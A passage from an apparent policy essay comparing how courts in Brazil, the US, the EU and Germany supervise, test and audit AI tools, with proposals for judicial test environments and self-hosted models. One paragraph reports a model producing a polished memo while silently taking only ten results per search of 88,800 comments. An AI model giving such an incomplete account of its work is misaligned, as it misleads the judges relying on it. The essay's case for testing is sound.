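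Brazil has come closest to having an AI supervisor inside the judiciary. Its National Council of Justice, a body made up mostly of judges, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. A court that develops or buys an AI tool must assess its risk and register it on a national platform. High-risk tools need an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring, and a national committee oversees how courts apply the rules. But the resolution treats software that helps draft judicial decisions as low-risk if the judge supervises it and settles the final version. As with the bank's credit memos, that safeguard depends on how carefully the judge reads the draft.

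The US federal judiciary has looser rules. In July 2025, a task force at its Administrative Office issued interim guidance on using, buying and securing AI tools. The guidance, which Ho and Martin describe as nonpublic, warns against delegating core judicial functions. The office's director told Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025 that the guidance advises staff to verify AI output independently and reminds them that they are accountable for their work. These checks can catch errors in individual cases, but the judiciary cannot learn from them how often a tool fails unless somebody collects the results.

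From December 2027, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will cover systems that help judges research and apply the law. A justice ministry that builds such a system would probably count as its provider, and a court that uses it as its deployer. The court will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, in addition to a deployer's usual duties. Purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments, are normally not classed as high-risk.

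The Act provides for an outside authority to supervise high-risk systems in courts, but forbids it to interfere with judges' independence or judicial work. The exact limit is not obvious. An inspector could surely ask for a summarising tool's error rate, but might not be allowed to read the summary a judge used in a pending case.

The German court presidents think supervision by the executive conflicts with the separation of powers, and recommend that the judiciary create its own supervisory bodies. They also want every AI tool to keep logs, even if it is not high-risk. In their view, courts should revalidate models and adjust or even withdraw any that have become worse. The judiciary should also own all the documentation, so that it can still explain its system after a change of staff or contractor.

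| Rules | Who tests | Who keeps records | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | The court that develops or buys the tool | The court, which also registers the tool nationally | The judiciary itself, under the national committee's oversight |
| US interim guidance | Staff check the output they use | Unknown, since the guidance is not public | Unknown |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider, which may be a justice ministry | The provider on design and tests, the court on use | A national authority that may not interfere with judicial work |
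| German court presidents' recommendations | The judiciary, for each purpose | The judiciary, including logs for low-risk tools | Supervisory bodies within the judiciary |

#### Choosing tasks that courts can test

The court presidents also note that courts can test a program that calculates legal aid by comparing its results with known answers. Language models are harder to test because a good summary may be followed by a bad one, and often more than one answer is acceptable. The presidents sensibly conclude that courts should adopt only uses they can test in a way others can follow, and begin with narrow ones such as extracting the date and author of each document in a file.

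By that standard, drafting the facts of a judgment is an ambitious task for the GSJ project. Two good judges may describe the same dispute differently, so reviewers would have to agree in advance which facts a draft must contain. Germany's state justice ministers nevertheless support part of the idea. In *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026), they say AI can help courts organise files and compare the parties' arguments, especially when thousands of people bring similar claims.

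The presidents also want courts to avoid, where possible, suppliers that do not disclose their training data. Yet they argue that the judiciary must build on open-weight models to keep control of its data, and they acknowledge that such models do not necessarily come with an account of their training data. Applied strictly, the recommendation on suppliers would exclude most open-weight models. Courts could test for bias directly, for example by changing only a party's name or nationality in a file and comparing the summaries.

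### A test environment run by the judiciary

Ho and Martin, of Stanford University, propose that the US federal judiciary set up a "playground", a secure place where judges and their staff can try several leading models. They cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work and nearly a quarter had no official policy on AI. Two judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and stated incorrectly that the court had denied motions it had granted.

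The judiciary would run the interface, control access and keep the evaluation records, but the models would stay on the vendors' computers. Judges would start with public documents. They could ask several models the same question, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research and known outcomes. The system would record which version of a model gave each answer. Contracts would forbid vendors from keeping the judges' data or training on it, and would require them to give notice of important changes.

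Stanford researchers tested their STARA system by repeating a survey of federal officials whom the president can dismiss only for cause, which Justice Stephen Breyer had attached to a 2010 opinion. STARA searched more than 60,000 pages of federal law in under an hour and found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list, plus at least eight plausible ones that he had missed. A court could test a model against its own finished research in the same way, though it should check any extra results before counting them as errors.

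In the other experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 analysed public comments on the repeal of some environmental regulations and produced a well-organised memo in 18 minutes. But its log showed that it had taken only the top ten results from each search of the 88,800 comments. A judge who read only the memo could not have known what was missing, so a court needs to test the model's searches as well as its memo.

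#### Hosting compared with building

A more ambitious proposal is for the federal judiciary to develop its own closed language model. Supporters argue that this would protect confidential material and give the courts more control over training data and bias. They concede that the model could still invent facts, and rely on experienced users to notice them.

Ho and Martin object that such a project is probably beyond US courts, which are short of staff and struggle with basic document management. They add that an on-premises system would have to use smaller, open models that are weaker than the best closed ones, although the gap seems to be narrowing.

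The first objection is strong against training a new model but weaker against hosting an existing one. South Korea's $7 million paid for development, whereas the hospital in Brussels runs a downloaded model on a $400,000 server. A court that hosted a model would still need people to maintain and test it. The playground needs staff too. Stanford's version has one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and its models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people.

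Whether the second objection holds depends on the task. A judge who wants help with a difficult constitutional question has good reason to prefer the strongest model, but a weaker model with a known error rate may be the better choice for sorting documents by date.

Self-hosting also solves two problems that Ho and Martin raise. AI companies are increasingly parties to lawsuits, and one that could see a judge's questions might adjust its arguments. A vendor could also give judges a different version of its product from the one everyone else gets. Ho and Martin want contracts to prevent both, but a developer cannot see or change what happens on a court's isolated server. The developer still influences the model through its training, and the German court presidents worry that foreign companies could sway many decisions this way unnoticed.

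The two approaches could work together. If the playground included an open-weight model on the judiciary's own machines, judges would have a fixed point of comparison when vendors updated their models. Validation would still require more than trying models out. A judge who asks five questions and likes the answers has learned something about the tool, but not its error rate. Courts could use the playground to measure error rates only if they agreed on test cases and on what counts as a critical error. Ho and Martin suggest regular sessions where judges and clerks share unexpected failures, which would be a good source of test cases.

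### Courts compared with banks and hospitals

Courts publish less about accuracy than the best-documented hospitals. Hokkaido's team reported results for 180 questions, broken down by type, and Saint-Luc's team published every comment from its pilot. None of the court projects described here has released anything as detailed about a self-hosted language model in use. However, this comparison makes hospitals look more open than most are, because academic medical centres write papers about their systems and most other hospitals do not. Leading Chinese hospitals disclosed no results for most of their DeepSeek deployments, and no test methods for any. Orange County's blind comparison is better than what those hospitals disclosed. It is also better in one respect than Bonn's pilot, which had no blinded review.

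Banks publish even less than courts, but bank examiners can see their validation results. If a court doesn't publish its results, there may be nobody outside the judiciary who can see them, so publication matters more for courts.

The public record does not show whether courts also test less. A court, like a bank, may have thorough results that it has never released. The German court presidents recommend evaluating each tool after its pilot, ideally with outside researchers, but suggest sharing the reports internally among the states. That would help other courts choose a tool, but a defendant's lawyer would still have no way of knowing how often the tool leaves something out.

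Courts could publish much more without endangering judicial independence, because an error rate for a summarising tool measures the software, not how a judge decided a case. For each tool, a court could publish the model and version, the task, the number of files tested and the critical errors found, while keeping the case files confidential.
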